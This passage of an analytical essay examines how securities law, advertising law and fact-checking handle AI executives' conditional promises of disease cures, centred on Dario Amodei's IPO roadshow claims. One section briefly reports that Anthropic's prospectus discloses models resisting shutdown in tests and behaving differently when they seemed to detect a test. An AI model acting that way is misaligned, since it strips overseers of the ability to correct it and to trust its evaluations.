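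The guidelines are voluntary, and they didn't stop businesses from selling unproven stem-cell treatments directly to patients. The bioethicist Leigh Turner counted 1,480 such businesses in the United States in 2021, about four times as many as he and the biologist Paul Knoepfler had found five years earlier. Most of the sellers had never worked in the research community that wrote the guidelines and had little to lose by ignoring them.

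## Securities and advertising law on qualified promises

Nobody can sue a scientist for ignoring the stem-cell guidelines, but companies that sell shares or products in the United States must obey securities and advertising law. Under securities law, a company's warnings count for a lot, even if they are deep inside a document that few investors finish. Advertising law starts from the impression an ordinary customer takes away, so a warning most customers would miss counts for little.

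### The safe harbour for forecasts

To reduce frivolous shareholder lawsuits, Congress in 1995 gave companies a "safe harbour", a legal protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong. *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, in the U.S. Code, protects a statement if the company identifies it as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make the results different. Without such warnings, the statement is still protected unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

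Investors learn much the same thing from a cautionary statement as from a condition. Whether a company says "we will sell the drug next year if regulators approve it" or "we expect to sell the drug next year, but regulators may reject it," investors learn that sales depend on regulatory approval. "If we do this right" would probably be too vague to count as a cautionary statement.

The rules are looser for spoken forecasts than for written ones. A chief executive on a call with investors can say that she is making a forecast, that results could differ, and that a document she identifies lists the reasons, without giving any of those reasons aloud. For written forecasts, the law firm Paul, Weiss found that courts have been inconsistent on whether the warning must appear with the forecast or can be in another document.

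FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* describes two 1999 appeals court rulings that show how the safe harbor works. In *Harris v. Ivax*, the court protected forecasts in a company's press releases because they came with sufficient warnings. In a case against Advanta, the court required investors to make specific allegations that the company's spokesperson knew the forecasts were false.

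Horwich argues in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that excellent warnings are a complete defence to a private lawsuit over a company's forecast, even if the speaker, such as the chief executive, knew the forecast was false. The wording of the law supports him, since it joins the two routes to protection with "or".

Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* explains that a warning isn't meaningful if it describes something as merely possible when the company knows it is already happening. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. An appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2023, and the Supreme Court later declined to decide the company's appeal.

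This rule affects how an AI company should describe its risks. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, Anthropic's prospectus discloses that its models tried to resist shutdown in tests and that some behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test. If the prospectus had said only that models "might" do these things, investors would have learned less than the company knew.

Congress excluded from the safe harbour any statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also limited the safe harbour to companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market. The safe harbour therefore didn't cover Anthropic's roadshow or prospectus.

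### Older rules that still apply

A company going public can fall back on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed before 1995. As Securities Law Blog summarises it, forecasts in an offering document aren't misleading if they come with adequate warnings about specific risks. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) adds that private companies can also use the doctrine, though the exact standard varies between courts.

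The best-known case concerns Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus for its bonds said that the owners believed the casino would earn enough to cover its debts. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. In 1993 an appeals court ruled against them because the prospectus had also warned that the casino had no operating history, faced strong competition and might not succeed. The court added that a vague warning about investment risk would usually not be enough.

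Courts also ignore puffery, which is praise too vague for a sensible investor to rely on. In 2009 an appeals court ruled that JPMorgan's claims to have "highly disciplined" risk management and to "set the standard for integrity" were puffery. "We can create an age of miracles" sounds like puffery with or without an "if", since no one could say what would make it false. A forecast that lists diseases and gives a date is harder to dismiss this way, but courts are inconsistent about what counts as puffery.

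The Supreme Court ruled on statements qualified by "we believe" or "I think" in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later alleged that some involved kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how they reached it. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it hasn't asked a lawyer or if its lawyers disagreed.

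Suppose an executive says "I think our AI will halve the length of clinical trials" after her researchers have told her they expect no effect. The words "I think" might not protect her. She would be safer if most of the researchers had supported the forecast and one had doubted it, because the Court said that investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion.

Leaving out a condition raises a different problem, which the Court addressed in *Macquarie* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored heavy fuel oil for ships. The United Nations shipping agency had adopted a limit on sulphur that threatened demand for this fuel, and investors complained that the company hadn't discussed it. The Court held unanimously that silence alone doesn't break Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's general antifraud rule, but that a half-truth can. It illustrated the difference with a child who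 doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them only that he had dessert.

An unconditional promise is more like a half-truth than a pure omission. But an investor would still have to show that leaving out the condition made the statement misleading, and a court would consider what else the company had told the market. If the company explains at length in its prospectus that AI might be dangerous, the investor will find it hard to argue that it hid the need for safety. Courts assume that a reasonable investor reads a company's statements together, although research on readers suggests that many people don't.

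### Why the video can sound bolder than the prospectus

According to Ropes & Gray's *Communications During an IPO*, a company that has publicly filed its plans may offer its shares orally, while separate rules govern written offers. Live roadshow meetings count as oral. Written material that goes beyond the official prospectus may count as a "free writing prospectus", which has its own rules (Securities Law Blog). Some electronic roadshows also count as written, and according to Practical Law (2011), a company going public must file a preliminary prospectus with a price range before using them.

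A recorded video usually falls under these rules. A first-time issuer doesn't have to file its recording with the SEC if it makes at least one version freely available to everyone. This rule helps small investors hear as much as big funds do, but it also helps explain why a sales pitch to investors can reach millions of people who never read the prospectus.

The SEC tries to keep a free writing prospectus tied to the official prospectus. The two must not conflict, and Securities Lawyer 101's *Free Writing Prospectus FWP Rules for Form S-1 Registration Statements* (2026) advises companies not to use a free writing prospectus to introduce a "competing disclosure narrative". It must also carry a notice directing investors to the official prospectus, as CertFuel's *Permissible Communications* explains. PwC's *Section 232 Rule 433* reproduces a January 2009 SEC staff answer that these rules don't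 allow paid infomercials, because a broadcaster can't make sure that each viewer receives the prospectus before or with the broadcast.

Google was subject to an older version of these rules in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's shares went on sale. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus, so investors had the founders' informal remarks and the company's warnings in one document. Google thereby accepted the stricter liability that applies to statements in a prospectus.

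Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the main legal reason for companies to write prospectuses cautiously. It makes a company liable for a materially false statement in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if the mistake was innocent. The company is also liable for leaving out a material fact that the law requires it to include. A roadshow video isn't normally part of that filing. Buyers who say the video misled them can sue under Section 12, but the company can defend itself by proving it took reasonable care. The general rule against fraud covers both the video and the prospectus, and investors who rely on it must show that the company acted deliberately or recklessly.

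The form of the documents also matters, because a prospectus has to include risk factors, while no rule requires a video to spend a set share of its running time on risk. If the risk factors run beyond 15 pages, the prospectus must also summarize them. Anthropic's summary alone had 18 points, according to NDTV Profit.

In July 2026, though, the law firm Sidley Austin told the SEC that companies and their underwriters generally "scrub" financial forecasts from roadshow materials because they fear liability and probably can't use the safe harbour. Sidley Austin's *IPO Modernization* (2026) says investors therefore don't see forecasts that managers use themselves. Amanda Rose, a law professor, has also told the SEC that excluding IPOs from the safe harbour prevents nearly all public forecasts by managers in those offerings. So a chief executive may find it legally easier to predict the end of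 Alzheimer's than next year's revenue. Shareholders can compare a revenue forecast with the accounts a year later and work out what the error cost them. A forecast about a disease may take a decade to prove wrong, and its connection to the share price is much looser.

The rules may soon change. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for ideas on modernising IPOs in May 2026. He also wants to reform the limits on what companies may say while going public, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Sidley Austin, which advises companies, underwriters and investors, proposed extending the safe harbour to IPOs and writing the bespeaks caution doctrine into the SEC's rules. Under these changes, companies could make bolder forecasts but would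 have a strong reason to say what those forecasts depend on.

Since January 2026, a company listing in the United Kingdom has been liable for certain forecasts labelled as such in its prospectus only if the people responsible were reckless or knew the forecasts were wrong.

Sidley Austin also wants the SEC to limit risk factors to perhaps 20 or 25 pages. It attributes their length to companies' fear of lawsuits over any risk they leave out. A shorter section would make an important condition easier to find, but the firm would also abolish the summary, the part a hurried reader is most likely to look at.

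No securities lawsuit or official inquiry over Anthropic's offering appears to have begun by the end of November 2026. That is weak evidence about the quality of the company's statements, because investors generally sue after a price has fallen, and people who bought in the offering can't recover damages under Section 11 while their shares are worth more than they paid. Business Today reported that Anthropic sold the shares at $83 and that they closed at $97.17 on the first day.

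### Advertising and the overall impression

The Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A claim that a product treats a disease usually requires trials in people. An advertiser who makes a claim first and looks for evidence afterwards has broken the law even if the product turns out to work.

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it gives to a reasonable customer. Its 1983 policy statement on deception warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. The FTC's guide to online advertising says that a disclosure can limit a claim but can't contradict it, so a seller can't put "cures insomnia" in large type and "not shown to cure insomnia" underneath.

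A condition can be a good disclosure. "This app will help you sleep if you use it every night" is acceptable if the seller has evidence about people who use it every night and displays the condition as prominently as the benefit. But the claim might still mislead most buyers if hardly anyone could use the app every night. The FTC took a similar view after the window advertisements described earlier, saying that sellers who promise savings of "up to" some amount should be able to show that customers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances.

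Advertisements for POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice, suggested that it could treat or prevent heart disease and prostate cancer, and described some of the research as "promising" or "preliminary". The FTC decided that one or two such adjectives didn't change the overall impression, because they put a positive spin on the studies instead of seriously limiting the claim. An appeals court upheld most of the FTC's decision in 2015. The FTC might treat "potentially curing diseases" the same way in an advertisement for a health product.

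The British advertising code has a very similar rule, under which qualifications may clarify a claim but must not contradict it. The code allows obvious exaggeration only if it doesn't materially mislead people, and it requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them.

Investors in the Taj Mahal bonds lost their lawsuit because the prospectus contained the warnings, whether or not they had read them. The FTC, by contrast, could still protect a juice drinker who overlooked a qualifier. This difference makes some sense because people spend more on shares than on juice and have more reason to study them, but it makes less sense for a retail investor who watches a clip of a roadshow on her phone, much as she would watch an advertisement.

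### Enforcement over claims about AI

The SEC and the FTC have both taken action against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice critics call "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC brought its first such cases against investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which sold legal help from a chatbot. Both agencies brought more cases in 2025.

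| Company | Regulator and date | What it claimed | What the regulator said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | SEC, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It couldn't support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | FTC, September 2024 | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It hadn't tested the chatbot against human lawyers | $193,000 payment |
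| accessiBe | FTC, January 2025 | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | The tool couldn't do so | $1 million payment |
| Presto Automation | SEC, January 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | People had to step in for most orders | Order to stop, no penalty |
| Nate | SEC, April 2025 | Its shopping app used AI to complete purchases | Contractors did the work by hand | Lawsuit and criminal charges against the founder |
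| Workado | FTC, April 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Order to stop, no penalty |

In each of these cases, the regulator could compare the claim with what the product already did. It could check, for example, whether Delphia used its clients' data. None of the companies got into trouble for predicting what AI would achieve in ten years, and adding an "if" to their claims would not have helped them. Presto's customers wouldn't have learned much from "if our AI works, it will take your orders" when the company was already selling the system.

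Regulators do sometimes act on predictions. Three of the other cases in Operation AI Comply involved businesses that promised customers a steady income from online shops, supposedly with the help of AI. The FTC alleged that one of them, Ascend, had taken at least $25 million from people who mostly never earned what it promised. Regulators can check a promise about a buyer's income against what earlier buyers earned, but there are no earlier cures for Alzheimer's to check Amodei's forecast against.

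Customers can sue as well. In June 2026, subscribers filed a federal class action accusing Anthropic of misleading people about the usage limits on its $200-a-month Claude Max plan, according to CNET's *Anthropic Sued Over Alleged False Advertising on Claude Max Subscription Usage Limits* (2026). This is only an allegation, and it concerns how much of an existing service customers get for their money, not what AI will do for medicine.

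### Promises to the public

An executive who tells a conference that AI will cure disease usually isn't offering shares or advertising a product. The FTC's rules on deception cover commerce, and American courts give political and social debate much stronger protection than advertising. Andreessen's essays argue for a policy, so they would almost certainly get this stronger protection, as would a cabinet secretary's remark that AI is going to cure cancer.

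The line between commercial speech and public debate isn't always clear. Nike used press releases and letters to defend the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and in 2002 the Supreme Court of California held that such statements could count as commercial speech even though they were part of a public debate. Nike settled the case the next year. But that dispute was about present facts, which Nike knew far better than its customers did, and nobody has comparable knowledge of medicine in 2036.

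Securities law can also apply to a speech to a general audience. If a listed company's chief executive makes a false claim that investors could be expected to rely on, it matters little whether he made it at a conference or in a filing. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its public statements carry this risk, but it can also use the safe harbour for forecasts unrelated to the offering. It is less clear whether a forecast about curing disease qualifies, because the safe harbour mainly covers statements about a company's finances, its plans and the assumptions behind them. "Our products will help to cure cancer" fits that description better than "cancer will be a relic of the past".

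Investors who lose money can ask a court to decide whether a company misled them. But suppose a voter hears that AI will cure her mother's Alzheimer's, isn't told that the cure depends on safe AI, and opposes a law requiring safety tests. She has no claim under securities or advertising law because she hasn't bought anything.

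## How critics and fact-checkers can keep the condition in view

A voter who opposes safety tests because she has heard that AI will cure her mother's Alzheimer's can't sue anyone, but a fact-checker could have told her what the cure depends on. Such predictions are harder to check than a minister's claim that unemployment fell last year, because nobody can look up the figures for 2036.

### Whether to judge predictions at all

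PolitiFact, an American site, rates politicians' statements on a scale from True to "Pants on Fire". Fact-checking covers facts, not opinions or predictions, according to an account of the site's methods by WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers. *8 tips for fact checking from PolitiFact* reports that Angie Holan, then the site's editor, told a meeting of fact-checkers in London that predictions are impossible to fact-check.

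The site's written rules are less definite. Adair (2013) doesn't mention predictions in *Principles of PolitiFact*. He asks whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable", expects speakers to supply the evidence, and judges them by the information available when they spoke.

PolitiFact has sometimes rated predictions. In March 2012 Rick Scott, then governor of Florida, said that President Obama's health care law "will be the biggest job-killer ever". Most of the law had not yet taken effect. Sanders (2012), in *Rick Scott calls health care law a ‘job-killer’*, said that the site normally preferred not to judge predictions, but rated this one False because it was spreading widely without proof. Scott's spokesman could cite only conversations with business owners. Republicans had also cited an official estimate, but under it the amount of labour would fall by only about half a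 per cent, partly because some older workers would choose to retire sooner.

PolitiFact's False rating, though, means that a statement "is not accurate", and Sanders had shown only that Scott couldn't support his forecast. If the law had later destroyed millions of jobs, the forecast would have been accurate, even though it was unsupported when he made it.

British fact-checkers differ in how often they check predictions. During the 2017 election campaign, almost two in five of Channel 4 FactCheck's full articles dealt with predictions, compared with one in ten of BBC Reality Check's. The charity Full Fact checks "specific claims" and not opinion, its editor explained in London Freelance's *Correcting the record*. Full Fact's *How we fact check* has no rule about forecasts. But because correct facts can support a misleading point, it tells staff to examine the assumption underneath a claim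 as well as the evidence for it, and an unstated condition is that kind of assumption.

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets standards for the profession in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, which is open to organisations that report on the "factual accuracy of statements". The commitments cover fairness, sources, funding, methods and corrections, and largely leave members to decide how to handle forecasts.

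Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened, and to treating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained one. They thought both practices assumed that facts are never open to interpretation, which leaves no room for honest political disagreement about them.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn on outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share a political bias, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future.

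Uscinski has the better argument about predictions. Ten fact-checkers might all rate "AI will cure cancer by 2036" False because they had consulted the same sceptical oncologists, and their agreement would be no evidence about 2036 beyond what the oncologists knew. This is a reason to avoid calling forecasts "true" or "false", but fact-checkers can still examine the evidence offered for them. They can report, for example, that the speaker cited no trial that supports the date, which anyone can check now.

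### What a fact-checker can establish today

Under Adair's rules, PolitiFact's writers look for "mitigating words or phrases" in a claim. They also read what the speaker said before and after it, and the question that prompted it. A fact-checker needs both habits to find a condition, because the condition may be in a phrase without an "if", such as "carefully wielded", or in a different sentence.

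Fact-checkers can also check the evidence behind a forecast, as Holan said. Her example was a pair of claims that new carbon rules would add 17 billion dollars a year to electricity bills and put an average of 224,000 more people out of work each year. Without needing to predict electricity bills, PolitiFact found that both claims came from a study of rules unlike the ones the government had proposed. The study's forecast was in effect conditional on those other rules, and the people quoting it had dropped the condition.

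Claims about AI and medicine often rest on something that has already happened. Demsas describes how Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted a story about a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine developed with help from ChatGPT. The chatbot helped the owner find the people and techniques that extended the dog's life, but it didn't make the vaccine or cure the dog. NDTV accepted that AlphaFold, which has mapped more than 200 million protein structures, is a real achievement, but pointed out that it doesn't prove AI can cure complex diseases within a decade.

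Fact-checkers can also report how far people have got with meeting the condition. They can check release dates, published policies and whether outside evaluators are present, though nobody can yet observe that advanced AI "is safe". In October, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*, Amodei responded to a critic of Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause by saying that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" when it delayed its Mythos models over hacking risks. A fact-checker could confirm the delay, but the size of the lead is Amodei's estimate. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic released a new version of one of its most powerful models days after he had called for a slowdown. An honest account of whether the industry is "doing this right" would include both the delay and the release, and people will weigh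 them differently.

Comparing what a speaker says in different places takes patience more than expertise. Rick Scott campaigned for governor in 2010 on a promise of 700,000 jobs in seven years. State economists already expected Florida to gain more than a million jobs by 2017 whoever won. When a reporter asked whether his jobs would be in addition to those, Scott said, "It's on top of that." He said the same in a televised debate. In office, he counted every new job towards the 700,000 and denied having promised more. Bowers (2011), in *Gov. Rick Scott changes the math for '700,000 jobs'*, used video of both statements to rate this a "Full Flop", PolitiFact's term for a complete change of position.

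Scott dropped a qualifier from his promise, which made it easier to keep by about a million jobs, whereas dropping "if AI is safe" from a forecast makes the forecast bolder. Critics and fact-checkers can show either change by quoting the earlier wording with its date.

Some earlier forecasts about AI can also now be checked. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. That narrower claim has some support, since Demsas lists reports of AI systems reading mammograms and other scans better than doctors.

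Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That October he said this was already true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, so his admirers can count the forecast as a success and his critics as a failure. Even if the forecast was right about programming, that is little evidence about medicine, where a forecaster also has to allow for years of human trials.

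### A procedure

A reporter or critic who meets an unconditional promise could take these steps:

1. Quote the claim in full, with any condition and the sentences around it.
2. If it has no condition, ask the speaker whether one applies.
3. Ask who controls the condition, and how likely the speaker thinks it is to be met.
4. Ask what would count as failure, and by what date.
5. Publish the answers with the date, including any refusal to answer.
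6. Compare the speaker's later statements with that record.

Holan advises contacting the speaker as early as possible, both out of fairness and because the speaker may have evidence that nobody else has. Some fact-checkers at the London meeting disagreed, because in their countries a powerful person with advance warning can threaten the reporter or get the article stopped. An AI company is more likely to send a general statement or not reply than to do either, so the reporter should ask questions with short answers, such as "Is the chance of meeting the condition above or below half?", which is harder to evade than "How confident are you about safety?"

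The third step gives listeners a number they need to work out the overall chance of a cure from the conditional claim. It also shows whether the speaker is predicting what other people will do or promising what she will do herself.

Scott's jobs promise shows what can happen without the fourth step. An opinion piece in The Capitolist, a Florida political site, pointed out that he never defined "normal growth", so nobody could tell which jobs his plan had created. In December 2014 he announced that he had passed 700,000 jobs. Gillin, writing for PolitiFact, still held him to 1.7 million, the promised jobs plus the growth that economists had expected. Gillin added that once government job losses were included, Scott had reached only 696,000, short even of his revised promise. PolitiFact could use that higher target because state economists had published a forecast before the election. No such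 baseline exists for "if we do this right", so a reporter has to ask for one.

A record of conditional claims also needs a "condition not met" entry, which PolitiFact's promise tracker lacks. According to *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, PolitiFact rates promises by results, not effort, so a politician can get "Promise Broken" because the legislature refused to cooperate. That is reasonable if she made the promise outright. If she made it only on condition that the legislature agreed, the fair entry is "condition not met", with a note on whether she did anything to bring that agreement about. Without the note, an AI developer who neglected safety would get the same entry as one who worked hard for it and failed.

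A change of wording doesn't prove bad faith. PolitiFact says its consistency ratings make no value judgement about politicians who change position, and some voters like them for it.

### The procedure applied to the roadshow

A fact-checker should quote Amodei's sentence about "relics of the past" alongside the one containing "if we do this right", and give each one's timestamp in the 42-minute video. An attentive viewer might well apply the condition to both sentences if they are seconds apart, but hardly anyone would if they are half an hour apart.

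A critic following these steps could ask Anthropic whether the forecast about the four diseases assumes that developers "do this right", and if so, which developers must do what. The critic could also ask whether Amodei thinks it more likely than not that they will, and whether the date allows for human trials of the usual length.

The company should also explain what "relics of the past" means. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that cancer killed 9.7 million people in 2022. Cutting those deaths by nine-tenths would be a great achievement, but cancer would still kill about a million people a year. Health agencies have had to define such terms before. The World Health Organization declared leprosy eliminated as a public health problem in 2000 because there was fewer than one registered case per 10,000 people, though doctors still diagnose many thousands of new cases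 every year. Amodei could choose a similar standard or a stricter one, as long as he chose it before the deadline.

His other statements from the same four months make up the beginning of a record:

| Date and place | Claim | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, post on X | It will be "possible to cure most human disease" | About 5 to 10 years | None |
| September, essay on slowing down | AI "could cure most major diseases" | 5 to 10 years | "Carefully wielded", in another sentence |
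| October, prospectus | AI has the potential to speed up medicine, "potentially curing" five kinds of disease | None | None for the benefit |
| 10 November, roadshow video | Four diseases "will be relics of the past" | Less than a decade | "If we do this right", in another sentence |
| November, second video | Three diseases could become relics of the past | 5, 10 or 15 years | None |
| 19 November, first day of trading | AI "could compress a century" of progress into a decade | None for any cure | AI is "sufficiently powerful" and works with people |

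Amodei has been fairly consistent about the scale of the benefit, but his verbs and deadlines vary. Of the six claims, only the one in the roadshow gives a date by which named diseases will be gone. His two conditions about care are in the essay and the roadshow, each in a separate sentence from the forecast.

The evidence for the date is thin. Financial Express noted at the end of its report that the prediction is Amodei's personal estimate, which no medical study or clinical trial supports. He does explain in *Machines of Loving Grace* why he expects faster progress. Kalinic also reports that Anthropic has bought several biotech start-ups and begun its own search for drugs, so it is at least working on what it promises. Independent experts also see value in the technology. Neerav Kaushal, a molecular biologist, told CBS News that AI speeds up research and helps direct it. But none of this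 supports the claim that four groups of diseases will end within ten years.

A fair verdict might read:

> Dario Amodei told investors in a video that he thinks cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Nobody can rate this true or false before November 2036. The date is his own estimate. He has published an argument for faster medical progress, but no study or trial supports the date, and most drug executives who have commented think it unlikely. Elsewhere in the video he said an "age of miracles" depends on whether "we do this right". He did not say whether the date depends on that too, or how likely that is. Anthropic only partly controls whether that condition is met, and Amodei says the most difficult safety work is still to come. The company's prospectus gives no date.

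This verdict includes the condition Amodei stated, because a critic who left it out would be as unfair to him as a headline that does the same. It also doesn't accuse him of dishonesty. Full Fact's editor says his team checks whether a claim is accurate and doesn't talk about people "lying". Gary Marcus, by contrast, said the promises in the video "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush", Kalinic reports. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos, after she misled them about what its machines could already do. Amodei was making a forecast, and he appears to believe it.

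The fact-checker should revise the verdict if Anthropic answers the questions. If Amodei said that he was assuming safe AI and much shorter trials when he gave the date, and that he thinks both are more likely than not, the fact-checker could replace "stated separately" with the condition itself.

### Headlines and advice for reporters

Most readers won't reach the verdict, so the headline matters more. The Editors' Code, which most British newspapers follow, forbids headlines that the text doesn't support. An editor at one of those papers would have risked a complaint by using Observer's headline about doubling human lifespans in five years, because Amodei had said "five or ten" and attached a condition. But "Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past" would easily comply, because it is an accurate quotation that the article repeats.

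The headline "Amodei predicts end of cancer within a decade but doesn't say what it depends on" is safer than "Cancer will be a relic of the past 'if we do this right', says Amodei". An editor might write the second one to help, but it would attribute to him a condition he didn't state and credit him with more care than he took.

*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is among the best-known guides to reporting on AI. It lists recurring faults they found in more than 50 articles from major outlets. Several apply here, including making unjustified claims about future progress, repeating a company's publicity language, treating its staff as neutral experts, and putting limitations where few readers will see them. A reporter who avoided these faults would have covered the roadshow better than most did.

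None of the eighteen items on Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist is specifically about conditions. A reporter could follow the whole list, describe the forecast sceptically and quote two oncologists, and still leave readers thinking that biology is the only obstacle. One more item would cover this: "Does the article say what the benefit depends on, and who is responsible for that?" Kapoor and Narayanan also didn't test whether reporters who use the checklist write more accurate articles.

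### Public records of claims

Joshi's 2026 audit of claims about AI and the climate shows that one researcher can record the evidence behind each claim in a spreadsheet. He could also have added one column for the condition in the original source and another for the condition in the company's version. Anyone could then have counted how often companies dropped the condition, as Google did with its emissions figure.

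Audits can be biased because the person who compiles one chooses which claims to include, and campaign groups paid for Joshi's. A fair audit of AI promises would set out its search terms beforehand, include careful claims as well as wild ones, and quote whole passages. Demsas's episode notes are a useful small record of what several AI leaders and American officials have said about curing cancer, with a link for each quotation. But most of the quotations are only a phrase long, such as "cure all disease", so readers must follow the links to learn whether the speaker set a condition.

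A record needed in 2036 also has to last until then. PolitiFact has followed some promises for years, and its archive survived a change of owner in 2018, but many news sites close or break their links. Holan recommends the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. Copies of videos and transcripts matter most, because Scott's denial failed only after reporters found the recordings.

Every entry in such a record and every fact-check also repeats the claim. People tend to find a statement more believable after encountering it several times, so psychologists once feared that corrections would backfire. Later experiments have mostly failed to find that effect, and *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, advises against withholding a correction for fear of it. Holan goes further and wants fact-checkers to keep repeating the check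 when a wrong claim keeps coming back.

This reassurance is weaker for forecasts, because the correction doesn't tell people the claim is false. A reader may forget "no trial evidence for the date" and remember "cancer, less than a decade". Fact-checkers can reduce this risk by always printing the forecast with its condition, or with the words "he gave no condition", and by keeping it out of headlines that end in a question mark.

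### Paired forecasts

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, lets them give one probability for an outcome if some earlier event happens and another if it doesn't. Once it is known whether the earlier event happened, the site scores the forecast whose condition came true and cancels the other. De Finetti's 1936 scheme likewise leaves a conditional undefined when its condition fails.

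A pair of conditional forecasts about medical AI would need a condition that outsiders can check. The condition might be that at least three of the five largest AI developers have independent evaluators working inside them by the end of 2028. The outcome might be that, by the end of 2036, the American regulator approves an AI-designed drug that halts Alzheimer's. Suppose forecasters put the chance of approval at 30 per cent if the condition is met and 20 per cent if it isn't, and the chance of the condition being met at 60 per cent. Their overall figure for approval should then be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 26 per cent. If they say 40 per cent when asked about the drug alone, they have failed to account for the condition.

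A gap of ten points wouldn't show that evaluators help to produce drugs. Companies might be more willing to let evaluators in when governments are competent and research is well funded, and those conditions might lead to the drug even without evaluators. Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on a question that won't be settled for ten years, and few may answer it. The condition "three of the five largest developers have evaluators" is also much narrower than "AI is safe", since companies could meet it and still fail badly at safety.

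An interviewer can use the format without a website or a crowd by asking the executive for the chance of the cure if developers manage the risks and the chance if they don't. An executive who gives nearly the same number for both is saying that safety makes little difference to the cures, which would surprise most audiences.

### What software does to an "if"

Automated fact-checking programs usually split a text into short claims, search for evidence about each one, and label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The splitting can remove a condition before any checking starts. For example, a text might say, "If developers manage the risks, AI will cure most cancers by 2036. Alzheimer's will follow within two years." A crude program would extract "AI will cure most cancers by 2036" and "Alzheimer's will follow within two years", dropping the condition that developers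 manage the risks. The second claim also depended on that condition, even though its sentence contained no "if".

In *Decontextualization* (2021), Eunsol Choi and colleagues addressed part of this problem by training a program to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that each keeps its meaning when it stands alone. The program mostly replaces pronouns, completes names and adds background. A program that had learned only those edits might turn the second sentence into "A cure for Alzheimer's will follow within two years of a cure for most cancers". That sentence is clear on its own, but it still lacks the condition. The rewrite therefore fails by Choi and colleagues' standard, because its meaning has changed.

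Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett argued in *Molecular Facts* (2024) that fact-checking programs often cut claims too small. A claim about a person may become impossible to check if several people share the name. But if a program adds too much detail, nobody can tell which part of the claim the evidence contradicts. They wanted each claim to contain just enough detail to be understood on its own. That should include any condition the speaker attached, since the claim means something else without it. This would be hard to do for a speaker with five conditions, because the program would have to produce a very long claim or choose which conditions to keep.

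Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson addressed lost conditions more directly in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). One of their examples is the statement that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when members failed to meet their obligations. A program that extracts only "the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers" will probably find evidence against it and mark a true statement as false. Their system, Claimify, skips sentences that contain nothing to verify and extracts no claim when it can't determine which reading is correct. In their tests, 99 per cent of its claims followed from their source sentences.

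This kind of test would detect that the "if" was dropped from the first sentence about cancer, because "AI will cure most cancers by 2036" doesn't follow from a sentence that makes it conditional. It could miss the second omission, because "Alzheimer's will follow within two years" does follow from its own sentence. To detect that one, a program would have to compare the claim with the whole passage. On the roadshow transcript, it would also have to determine whether "if we do this right" applies to a forecast in another sentence, and careful readers could disagree about that.

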